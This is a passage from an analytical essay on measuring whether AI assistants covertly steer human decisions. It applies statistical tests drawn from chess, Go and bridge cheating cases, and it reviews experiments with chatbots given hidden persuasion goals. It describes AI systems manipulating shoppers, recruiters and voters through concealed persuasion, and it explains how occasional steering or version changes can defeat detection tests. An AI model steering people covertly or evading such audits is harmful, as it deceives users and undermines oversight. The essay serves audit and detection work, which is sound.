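All these calculations assume that the analyst knows p. Suppose the analyst assumes 0.50, but the recruiter would choose the favoured candidate 55% of the time without any AI. After 2,500 decisions without AI influence, this recruiter will have about 1,375 agreements, while the analyst expects 1,250. The expected z-score is 5, the same as for the steered recruiter, and the likelihood ratio for 1,375 agreements is about 274,000 in favour of steering, so both measures wrongly indicate AI influence.

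More data make the error worse, as with an underrated junior in chess. The expected z-score is 2 after 400 decisions, 5 after 2,500 and 10 after 10,000, by which point almost every uninfluenced recruiter with a 55% baseline would exceed the threshold. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because the expected z-score will exceed any threshold once the sample is large enough.

Regan can at least adjust for young players' expected improvement, but a company that has just bought a recruitment assistant has no comparable adjustment for its baseline. A change in the applicants, the job description or the manager could easily put that baseline off by five points.

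Estimating the baseline from records also adds random error. If the analyst has 2,500 unaided decisions and 2,500 later ones, the expected z-score for an L of 0.10 falls from 5 to 3.5, because both agreement rates are uncertain. The analyst would need 5,000 decisions of each kind to bring it back to 5.

Braun and colleagues deal with this by using a deliberately high estimate of how often honest students would choose the AI's wrong answer. They take the highest of the researchers' estimates, which a teacher may raise but not lower. They also tried assuming a probability of one half for every such answer, but the test would then have to flag about 1 honest student in 50 to keep catching 95% of copying students. An analyst who doesn't know p well therefore has to choose between a baseline that may be unfair and a much less useful test.

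As in chess, it helps to report the baseline at which the result would look ordinary. For 1,375 agreements in 2,500 decisions, raising the baseline from 50% to 53% reduces the z-score from 5 to 2. With an L of 0.30, the recruiter would agree on about 182 of 280 decisions. This also gives a z-score of 5, but reducing it to 2 would take a baseline of 59%. The second result is much more convincing because an estimate of the baseline is less likely to be wrong by nine points than by three.

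### Innocent reasons to agree with an AI

People often agree with an AI because both have seen the same evidence. Suppose a nurse and an assistant each classify 30% of patients as urgent. If their judgements were unrelated, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of patients. But they both look at the same pulse and blood pressure, so they might well agree on 85% without any influence. An analyst who used 58% as the baseline would expect 232 agreements in 400 cases, find 340 and calculate a z-score of nearly 11.

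The baseline therefore has to depend on each patient's condition. Romero and colleagues do something similar for exams by estimating the probability of each answer from the question and the student's ability. In triage, several nurses could assess the same patients' records without the assistant. If nine out of ten of them call a patient urgent and the assistant does too, another nurse's agreement with the assistant is very weak evidence that it influenced the decision.

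Shared training can have the same effect. Romero and colleagues warn that two students with very similar schooling are likely to give similar answers. A bank may teach its officers to be wary of applicants who have recently changed jobs, and then build the same rule into its assistant. Comparing these officers with those at another bank would then be misleading. A better comparison group would be colleagues who had the same training but don't use the assistant.

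The AI may also have learned from people. If a hospital trains an assistant on its nurses' past decisions, the assistant will agree with them because it predicts them well. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish AI ratings from human ones using only the scores and the items rated. Among 20 AI models, those that ranked higher for matching human preferences were harder to detect. In the steering model, a more human-like AI has a higher p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.85 increases the number of decisions needed for an L of 0.10 from 2,500 to about 14,200.

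People can also learn from an AI and later apply what they learned without its help. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) studied the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players. It measured how far players' decisions fell short of an AI's, both to study how players honestly adapted after AlphaGo and to examine one player's cheating. The cheating player's average gap was 1.02 in the match with AI help and 2.35 in her other matches. An investigator should therefore expect a smaller gap from both cheating and successful study.

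Chess rules separate learning from an engine before a game from consulting one during it, but the distinction is less clear at work. A doctor who learned a sound rule from an AI last year is a better doctor for it. But if the AI taught the doctor to prefer one company's drug without good reason, that advice still affects patients, even if the doctor no longer uses the AI. The doctor's choices could look the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to examine the advice itself.

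### Assistants that are unknown or keep changing

A chess investigator doesn't have to know which engine a player used, but a hiring investigator may need to know which AI assistant was used, because two assistants may favour quite different candidates. Braun and colleagues designed their assignment around three AI assistants and then tested it on three others. It worked well for one of the new assistants. For the other two, catching 95% of copying students would have meant flagging about 26% of honest ones.

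If the investigator doesn't know what the assistant favours, the test has to cover several possibilities. With 20 suppliers, the chance that at least one will reach a z-score of 3 by luck is up to about 2.7%, compared with 0.13% for a supplier named in advance. Raising the threshold to about 3.8 brings the overall risk back to 0.13%, but requires about 60% more decisions. That increase is moderate, but the search becomes much more demanding if the assistant could favour any combination of supplier, price and delivery time.

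A change of assistant can hide steering completely. Suppose the first version favours supplier A for 1,250 decisions and the second favours supplier B for the next 1,250, with an L of 0.10 throughout. The officer picks A 55% of the time with the first version and 45% with the second, which averages 50%, so the z-score for A is zero. An analyst who knows the date of the change can count agreement with each version separately and recover the full expected score of 5. Employers that want to run this test should therefore keep a dated record of each version, its settings and its recommendations.

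People may also use several assistants at once. On one set of ratings, mixing several AI models reduced the score of Li and colleagues' detector from 99.8% to 66.9%. (The score, called F1, falls with both missed cases and false alarms.)

Even a correct flag doesn't identify the cause. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that an audit may show that an AI behaves differently from a reference version without showing why. The operator might have installed a new model, rewritten its instructions or changed which documents it retrieves. When the test is on human choices, the investigator must first show that the AI caused the change in those choices at all.

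### Persuasion that lasts

The steering model treats each decision separately, as if the person sometimes follows the AI and then returns to normal. Persuasion may not work like that, because a single changed belief can affect hundreds of later decisions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) counts covert influence on a person's beliefs and emotions as manipulation, not only influence on decisions.

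An assistant might convince a loan officer that restaurants are bad risks. The officer then rejects more restaurant loan applications, even on days when the assistant is switched off. An analyst who compares days with and without the assistant will find no difference and may wrongly conclude that it has no influence. The baseline has to come from before the persuasion or from officers who never used the assistant.

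Changed beliefs also make decisions depend on one another. People revise their opinions for innocent reasons too, such as one bad loan, and each revision can affect a series of cases. Suppose decisions come in batches of 20 similar applications, and any two decisions in a batch have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the total is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be if the decisions were independent, so a z-score of 5 falls to 5/√2.9 ≈ 2.9. Regan's correction for related chess moves is only 10–15%, so applying it to loan decisions could leave the z-score far too high.

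*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measures the shift in people's beliefs instead of waiting for their decisions. A bank could do the same by asking its officers every few months to estimate the default rate for restaurants. This would take far fewer observations than a test on decisions, but someone would have to think beforehand to ask about restaurants. A shift might also be justified. If the assistant showed an officer accurate default figures, the officer's new opinion would be an improvement, but neither the survey nor the pattern of refusals would distinguish it from manipulation.

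### Testing groups instead of individuals

Employers often give the same assistant to a whole team, so an investigator can pool the team's decisions. If 50 officers make 400 decisions each, the pool contains 20,000. With an L of 0.10 and independent decisions, the expected z-score is 14 for the pool, compared with 2 for one officer.

A more important advantage of testing groups, which that comparison leaves out, is that differences between honest people largely cancel out. Suppose officers' unaided baselines average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About one honest officer in six would then have a baseline of 55% or more, and after 2,500 decisions at least half of these officers would exceed a z-score of 5. The average baseline of a group of 50 would have a standard deviation of only 0.7 points.

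When both this variation and ordinary luck are included, a five-point rise is 6.3 standard deviations for the group but only 0.9 for one officer with 400 decisions. The test can therefore detect fairly light steering across a team even when it has almost no chance of identifying a steered individual.

Errors that affect everyone don't cancel out. If a new company policy moves all 50 officers five points towards the favoured option, the group result will look as incriminating as if an AI had steered them. Ideally the employer would randomly assign different advice to different teams and compare their decisions, although *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that high-stakes fields often can't randomise the final decisions themselves.

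In peer review, a group result can reveal AI use without showing how many decisions the AI influenced. *Twice-Told Critiques* reports that its main detector flagged 35.5% of the reviews for ICML 2025, an AI conference that had banned the use of language models. The detector flags only about 0.1% of older human reviews, so chance can't explain that rate. But it also flags 39.5% of human reviews that an AI has only polished, so the 35.5% figure doesn't show how many reviewers let an AI form their opinion of the paper.

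Exam officials in Colombia already act on group results. According to Romero and colleagues, the officials look for rooms with an unusually large number of copying flags and make everyone in those rooms retake the test under stricter supervision. Officials don't have to decide which students cheated, though honest students lose time. An employer could respond to a flagged team by switching off the assistant for a few weeks and having other staff decide a sample of the old cases again. Acting on group results suits covert steering better than exams, because the main suspected cause is software that the whole team shares.

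## How strongly AI systems steer people, and how many decisions show it

The calculations so far have used invented values of L, the share of decisions on which a person follows the AI. Controlled experiments provide some measured values. L can be nearly 0.5 when a chatbot pushes a product hard and about 0.2 when it hides what it is doing. It is probably close to zero when the chatbot waits for a natural opening in everyday conversation. Most of these experiments recorded only one to three choices per person, so they show the effect on a group much better than they show what one person's record would look like.

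### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. About 400 people used an ordinary search page, and four other groups of about 400 each talked to a chatbot. The detection score in the table is the share of each person's suspicions that were right, averaged across people, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

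| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

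Persuasion more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, people were less likely to notice it, but it was also less effective, partly because the chatbot criticized the other books less. In the persuasion groups, people chose sponsored books most often when the chatbot added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly, although the researchers didn't vary these techniques experimentally. The imagined purchasing assistant did something similar when it gave one supplier's weak points fewer words.

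Participants could keep their book or swap it for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. So asking people whether they are happy with a decision wouldn't reveal this kind of steering. When participants learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups.

Random sponsorship also solves the baseline problem. Whatever people's tastes, about 20% of unsteered choices should land on a sponsored book.

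### Purchases, job candidates and petitions

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 233 people. Each person faced three imaginary dilemmas, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the assistant was neutral, and another had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option.

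In the purchasing dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option 61.4% of the time with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional dilemmas, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics in addition to its hidden goal made it no more effective.

Recruiters may follow biased advice even more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened applicants for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations that favoured some racial groups. The applicants were equally qualified, and participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). With biased advice, they chose the favoured applicants up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026),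 a paper on measuring bias in language models. Because 90% is the strongest result, it shouldn't be taken as the typical recruiter's rate.

Political persuasion can change actions too. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, collected 17,950 responses from British adults who talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. Some chatbots tried to get people to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The control group discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

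### How many decisions these effects require

Let p be the control group's rate and q the steered group's rate. The earlier formula for the number of decisions then becomes

decisions needed = z² × p(1 − p) / (q − p)²

For concealed persuasion in the book experiment, p is 0.268 and q is 0.407. An expected z-score of 5 therefore requires about 254 decisions (25 × 0.196 / 0.0193).

| Experiment | Control | Steered | Decisions moved | Number for an expected z of 2.5 | Number for an expected z of 5 |
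|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, persuasion | 26.8% | 61.2% | 34% | 10 | 41 |
| Salvi and colleagues, concealed persuasion | 26.8% | 40.7% | 14% | 63 | 254 |
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 33% | 12 | 46 |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 30% | 8 | 32 |
| Wilson and colleagues, strongest result | 50% | 90% | 40% | 10 | 39 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, second experiment | 20% (assumed) | 39.7% | 20% | 26 | 103 |

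These numbers are based on the assumptions that everyone is equally easy to steer, that decisions are independent, and that the AI has the same effect on a person's 200th decision as on the first. They also depend on the investigator knowing the control rate and which option the AI favours. The smallest numbers are especially rough because the bell curve is a poor approximation for only eight or ten decisions.

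The number of decisions needed depends heavily on the control. The table compares the concealed persuader with a chatbot that already listed sponsored books first, so it measures only what persuasion added. With that control, it takes 254 decisions to reach an expected z-score of 5. It would take 93 if the same steering were compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The main text reports the increase in petition signing but not the share of the control group that signed. If that share was 50% instead of 20%, the number of petitions needed for an expected z-score of 5 would rise from 103 to 161, which is more than most people face in a lifetime.

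Sabour and colleagues' abstract gives different figures for purchases, 62.3% and 35.8%, which would raise the number of decisions needed for a z-score of 5 from 46 to 82. The table uses the figures from their detailed results, which add up to 100% across the possible outcomes. Both sets of figures count switches to any of the three harmful options, not only the one the assistant favoured, so counting only the favoured option might give a different result.

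When the steering is concealed, fewer people notice it, and by the figures above, an investigator needs about six times as many decisions to detect it.

### Thousands of people or one person's record

In the group whose chatbot concealed its persuasion, about 164 of 403 people chose a sponsored book. About 108 would have done so if the chatbot had only listed those books first. Persuasion accounts for roughly 56 of the sponsored choices, but the results don't show which ones. A sponsored choice is only 1.5 times as probable with concealed persuasion as without it (0.407 / 0.268), so a single choice is very weak evidence that the chatbot was persuading that person.

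Three choices are not much better evidence. If someone in Sabour and colleagues' experiment switched to a harmful purchase all three times, and the switches were independent, the likelihood ratio would be (0.614 / 0.283)³, or about 10. The experiment's z-score of about 5 for the same effect came from comparing 234 decisions from 78 people.

An average can also hide large differences between people. Concealed persuasion in the book experiment corresponds to an L of 0.19. This could mean that every shopper follows the chatbot on 19% of choices, or that 19% of shoppers always follow it and the rest never do. Both would produce the same result when each person chooses only once. In the second case, a shopper who always follows the chatbot would reach an expected z-score of 5 after about nine choices, while the test would never find steering in the others because they aren't steered.

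Some experiments do record more decisions per person. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, each participant judged 300 groups of faces as more happy or more sad. After each judgement, they saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed. The first figure is close to a direct measurement of L.

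With an L of 0.327 over 300 decisions, the expected z-score is 5.7 if the person would have agreed with the AI half the time anyway, and 2.8 if they would have agreed 80% of the time. In the 80% case, an investigator who also had the person's first answers would see about 20 switches towards the AI and perhaps one away from it, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a z-score of 2.8.

Repeated choices also allow a comparison with the same person's earlier behaviour. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* measured people's gender stereotypes before and after they received AI-written character descriptions. People's choices moved in opposite directions depending on whether the descriptions reinforced or challenged the stereotypes. The researchers report the effect as a difference between average scores, which doesn't convert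 into a number of decisions.

### Wrong advice to doctors

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

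If we treat each incorrect rating as a sign of influence, the 12 misleading cases give an expected z-score of about 5.2 for an inexperienced radiologist and 3.3 for a very experienced one. One person's record could therefore be enough to at least raise a flag. But the baseline error rate comes from cases where the AI's suggestion was right. Unaided radiologists might make more mistakes, which would lower both scores.

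The researchers also knew which suggestions were wrong and had made them common. If a real system misled its users on one mammogram in 100, a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to see 12 misleading cases, and someone would have to determine the right answer for each.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports another experiment, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline.

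Doctors in a real clinic may be less easily steered. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received an AI-written report before seeing a patient. A classifier couldn't reliably tell their notes from those of doctors who had no report, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the AI wholesale, but weaker evidence about steering, because the chatbot was meant to prepare patients' information, not to favour a treatment.

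### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The most realistic experiment found the weakest steering. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. The control group used the chatbot without this instruction. So did a third group, but they had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

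Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the covert persuasion produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. The 95% range for the one-point shift is −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could easily be zero.

The chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

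An investigator can't work out from a shift on an attitude scale how many choices will change. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between how far different chatbots and prompts moved people's attitudes and how many signatures they gained. The yes-or-no question allows a rough illustration. If steering raised a person's rate of choosing the favoured option from 50% to 51%, it would take about 15,600 decisions to reach an expected z-score of 2.5 and 62,500 to reach 5. Even with a shift of 3.7 percentage points, the top of the range, reaching 5 would take about 4,600.

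Detecting a shift this small takes many people, even when their data are pooled. The 0.034 shift has a standard error of 0.018, so data from 2,566 people gave a z-score of about 1.9. Reaching a z-score of 5 with the same design would take roughly 18,000 people. The chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. The researchers knew which way it was pushing each person, but an outsider who looked only at total support would have missed much of the effect because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

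The test on choices becomes much harder when an assistant tries to steer only occasionally and nobody records when. Suppose an assistant has an L of 0.19, as in the concealed book experiment, but tries to steer only one decision in ten. An investigator who knows which decisions those are needs 254 of them, which means collecting 2,540 decisions in all. An investigator who doesn't know must count every decision, which lowers the overall L to 0.019 and raises the number needed to about 25,400.

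### Mixed results and fading effects

An AI with a covert goal doesn't always steer people, even when the conversation is about the subject of that goal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The AI had a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, investments or food supplements. The control group read slanted information cards, so the experiment measured whether the AI steered people better than one-sided text did.

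The AI changed more minds about policy and investments, but the results for supplements were mixed. In one comparison, people who talked to it were less likely than people who read the cards to strengthen their initial preference. The researchers also measured two actions for each topic, such as signing a petition or staking a bonus, and the AI had a significant effect on only two of the six.

Manipulative language was a poor guide to how strongly the AI steered people. On policy questions, the AI used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of its replies when it had only a hidden goal, and in 30.3% when the researchers also told it to use them, but the two versions were about equally persuasive. An auditor who searched the conversations for appeals to guilt or fear could therefore miss a chatbot that steers people about as well without them.

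Shifts in opinion often fade, though not completely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The shift was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. Averaging a year of decisions may therefore dilute an effect that was strongest in the days after a conversation.

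People can also keep habits they learned from an AI after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments with a simulated medical task in which people who had worked with a biased AI repeated its errors when they later worked alone. This is another reason to take the unaided baseline from decisions made before anyone used the AI.

### Who notices, and whether warnings help

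Few people notice steering, even when it works well. In the book experiment, 22.3% of people noticed bias when the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 14.6% when it was also hiding the attempt. Those who noticed usually identified the right books. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about hidden motives, but 13.2% of people with the manipulative purchasing assistant mentioned them. Giving the assistant psychological tactics raised that share to 28.9% without making the assistant more effective.

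Wilson and colleagues found that an AI's hiring advice could in some circumstances sway even people who thought it was poor or unimportant.

In the eight-week experiment, users rated the covert chatbot about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them. That difference has a z-score of about 2.8, compared with 1.9 for the change in their opinions, so surveying users about a chatbot's behaviour may reveal steering sooner than tracking their beliefs. The same users were also slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot.

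Evidence on warnings is inconsistent. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning roughly halved the change in beliefs. In the book experiment, a warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase, so the result doesn't show that labels do nothing.

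Warnings failed more clearly with writing assistants. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended this to other topics with 2,582 people. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of its bias. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift.

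The successful warning described how a chatbot might mislead people, whereas a "Sponsored" label only identifies a product. That may explain part of the difference in results, but the experiments also used different tasks and measured different outcomes. A person arguing with a chatbot can look for missing facts, while someone who accepts a suggested phrase may not think of it as an argument.

A warning that reduced steering would also make the remaining steering harder to prove. If it halved L for the concealed bookseller, reaching an expected z-score of 5 would take about 1,000 choices instead of 254.

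## Attempts to detect AI use in other human choices

In the steering experiments, researchers knew whom an AI had tried to influence because they had set up the attempts. People have also tried to infer AI use, and other hidden help, from choices or writing alone. The closest case to chess is the board game Go, where honest learning can look much like cheating in the game records.

### Go professionals before and after AlphaGo

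Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The best professionals were stronger than any program until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Strong free programs followed in 2017, and professionals began training with them.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the Go engine KataGo to grade 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The grade is based on the difference between the player's chance of winning after their move and the chance after KataGo's preferred move. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97 out of 100.

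Move quality in Go changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. About 40% of moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved similarly. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Memorised engine moves therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) measured AI's effect on professional Go players in 750,990 moves from 2015 to 2019. Before the free program Leela came out in February 2017, the average move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning chance compared with the AI's best move. Afterwards this gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%, and young players improved the most.

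The confessed cheat in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* had a gap 1.33 points smaller with AI help than in her other matches. Honest training seems to have improved the average professional by more than half as much, though the two studies counted different moves, so their figures are only roughly comparable. A test with a baseline from before 2017 would therefore flag an honest professional who had improved that much. If the gap varies from move to move as much as the cheat's did (a standard deviation of 4.3 points), the expected z-score would reach 5 after about 810 moves, or 16 games with 50 counted moves each.

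There is good evidence that AI training caused the improvement. Korean professionals improved little in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, when they could see its moves but not its analysis. They improved much more after October 2017, when the free program Leela Zero began showing them likely continuations and winning chances. Professionals who couldn't train with these programs because they were doing military service didn't improve.

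Some changes in Go play began before AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "tension", or how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. Professionals now play with nearly as much tension as the engine Leela Zero, but the increase began after 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. An analyst who compared only 2005 with 2020 would wrongly attribute the whole increase to AlphaGo.

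Professionals have also converged on the same openings. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined the first eight moves in each corner of the board. The ten most common patterns of 2021 made up 67% of the patterns used by the top tenth of players that year, up from 4% in 2003. Players also spent less time on these patterns than before. Fast, engine-approved opening moves are therefore normal for a well-prepared professional, so a Go investigator should start counting moves later in the game, as chess analysts do.

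### Cheating cases in Go

*Go player cheated using AI* (Park, 2020) reports that the Korea Baduk Association suspended a 13-year-old Go professional for a year after her opponent complained and she admitted using AI in an online match.

*Measuring Human Adaptation* compares 50 of her moves from that match with 2,375 from her other 51 matches. The 1.33-point difference between the averages is 4.2 standard errors, but that calculation relies partly on how little her assisted moves varied. To find out how often she would play that well alone, an investigator should use the variation in her ordinary moves. The average of 50 such moves has a standard deviation of 4.30/√50, or 0.61, so the assisted match is only 2.2 standard deviations better than usual.

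If her gaps followed a bell curve, that would happen in about 1 game in 70. The figure is rough because they don't, and because moves in the same game are related. Still, a career of 52 honest games could easily include one this good, so the case against her depends on the confession. Her median gap fell only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.60, which suggests that the AI mostly helped her avoid large mistakes.

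*Derived metrics for the game of Go* describes a more specific sign of AI use. Most Go engines maximise the chance of winning, not the margin. Once that chance reaches about 98%, they start giving away points that aren't needed to win. In two of the paper's four online games, a player made almost no mistakes until that point and became sloppier afterwards. But people also play safe when they are ahead, and nobody confessed in those games. The same tools helped catch a cheat at a real tournament who confessed, but according to the paper, fully automatic detection is unlikely ever to be feasible because of false positives.

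According to notices from the Go server Pandanet (2018), the referee of a European team championship decided in March 2018 that the Italian player Carlo Metta had used the Go program Leela in a game against Israel. The penalty was forfeiture of his league games and a two-season ban. An appeals committee reversed the decision in May.

In the forum thread *Decision*, the league manager explained that he counted a move as similar if it was among Leela's top three choices and gave up no more than 5 percentage points of winning chance. Between moves 50 and 150, 98% of Metta's moves were similar (presumably 49 of 50), compared with 70–80% in several of his in-person games. Another forum member found 89% for a different player of similar strength. The table treats each move as independent.

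| Assumed similarity without AI | Chance of at least 49 similar moves out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 5,200 |
| 89% | 1 in 47 |

jlt, in *Decision*, pointed out that the league had already played 60 games, so at 89% at least one honest player should have reached Metta's score. That may be too generous, since 89% was the highest figure anyone had found and came from a small sample. But the manager's own baseline also came from only a few games. Forum members asked whether he had chosen moves 50 to 150 beforehand, and one contributor to *Decision* found that Leela initially preferred Metta's 51st move but changed its choice after a longer search.

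The Pandanet Go European Team Championship Appeals Commission's *Decision on the Italian Appeal* called Metta's performance exceptional and accepted that the manager had acted in good faith. It still held that the analysis didn't prove cheating beyond reasonable doubt, and recommended filming players in future. This was sensible, because the score was a good reason to watch Metta's next games but not to ban him.

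Go officials have also punished an accuser. After Li Xuanhao beat South Korea's Shin Jin-seo in December 2022, Li's teammate Yang Dingxin hinted that Li had used AI. The Chinese Weiqi Association found no evidence of cheating and banned Yang from nearly all competitions for six months, Global Times reported.

The evidence was much more persuasive in Global Times' *Chinese Go player Qin Siyue banned for 8 years for AI cheating* (2025), which reports that referees found Qin with a phone and an AI program during a routine check.

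### Hidden information in bridge

In bridge, two pairs of partners compete, and each player sees only some of the cards. Partners may exchange information only through their bids and the cards they play. Some cheat by secretly telling each other which cards they hold. The help comes from a person rather than an AI, but the test for it avoids the problem with detecting AI use in Go, because honest study can't reveal a hidden card.

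Schneier (2016) explains in *Cheating at Professional Bridge* that investigators look for plays that should fail given what the player is allowed to know but consistently succeed. *Detecting Cheating at Bridge*, a forum summary of work by Nicolas Hammond, describes this as too much success at what should be random guesses. Suppose a player faces 100 decisions in which the visible cards give no reason to prefer either of two plays. An honest beginner and an honest champion should both be right about 50 times. A player who is right 70 times has a z-score of 4, which greater skill can't explain. In practice, earlier bids and plays often contain clues, so the analyst has to show that each decision was a guess.

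The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) uses software called EDGAR to detect cheating in online games. Its developers, the EDGAR Association, first check that each new detector separates known cheats from an equal number of known innocent pairs. Next they check that it doesn't mistake an unusual style, expert play or beginners' play for cheating. Finally they run it on thousands of pairs to look for false positives. The software counts actions that point to innocence as well as those that point to cheating, which guards against an accuser who collects only suspicious hands.

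EDGAR's developers say that human investigators confirmed every pair it flagged in large trials during its development. This would be stronger evidence if the investigators had judged the pairs without knowing which ones EDGAR had flagged. In a letter to members, the ACBL (2024) called EDGAR "simply a tool for flagging suspicious activity". Investigators writing for BBO, an online bridge site, likewise treated statistics as one of several kinds of evidence.

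A similar test might detect covert steering by an AI assistant. Suppose a purchasing officer tends to choose suppliers that secretly pay the assistant's operator. If the officer does not know about the payments, the assistant is a likely link between them and the officer's choices. The investigator would still have to rule out that those suppliers made better offers.

### AI-written papers and peer reviews

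Researchers can estimate how much of a large collection of writing involved AI without deciding who used it. One method, which *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) applies to scientific papers, measures word frequencies in samples of human and AI text, then finds the mixture of the two that best fits the whole collection. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites two early results. Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had substantially modified 16.9% of the sentences in peer reviews for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language technology. Kobak and colleagues looked for a sudden excess of certain words and concluded that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024.

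The mixture method depends on which AI text the analyst uses for comparison. Two such studies of the same computer-science abstracts produced estimates of 18% and 35%, according to Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. Their own method needs no AI samples. They fit a straight line to a word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extend it to predict how often people would use the word now without AI. If q is the share of papers that contain the word and p is the predicted share, then

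share of papers with AI help ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against a prediction of 33%. At least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of the abstracts must therefore have had AI help. The true share equals this minimum only if every assisted abstract contains the word. Holzwarth and colleagues get closer to the true share by using sets of words, so that nearly every assisted paper contains at least one of them. They estimate that 89% of full papers from December 2025 had some AI help.

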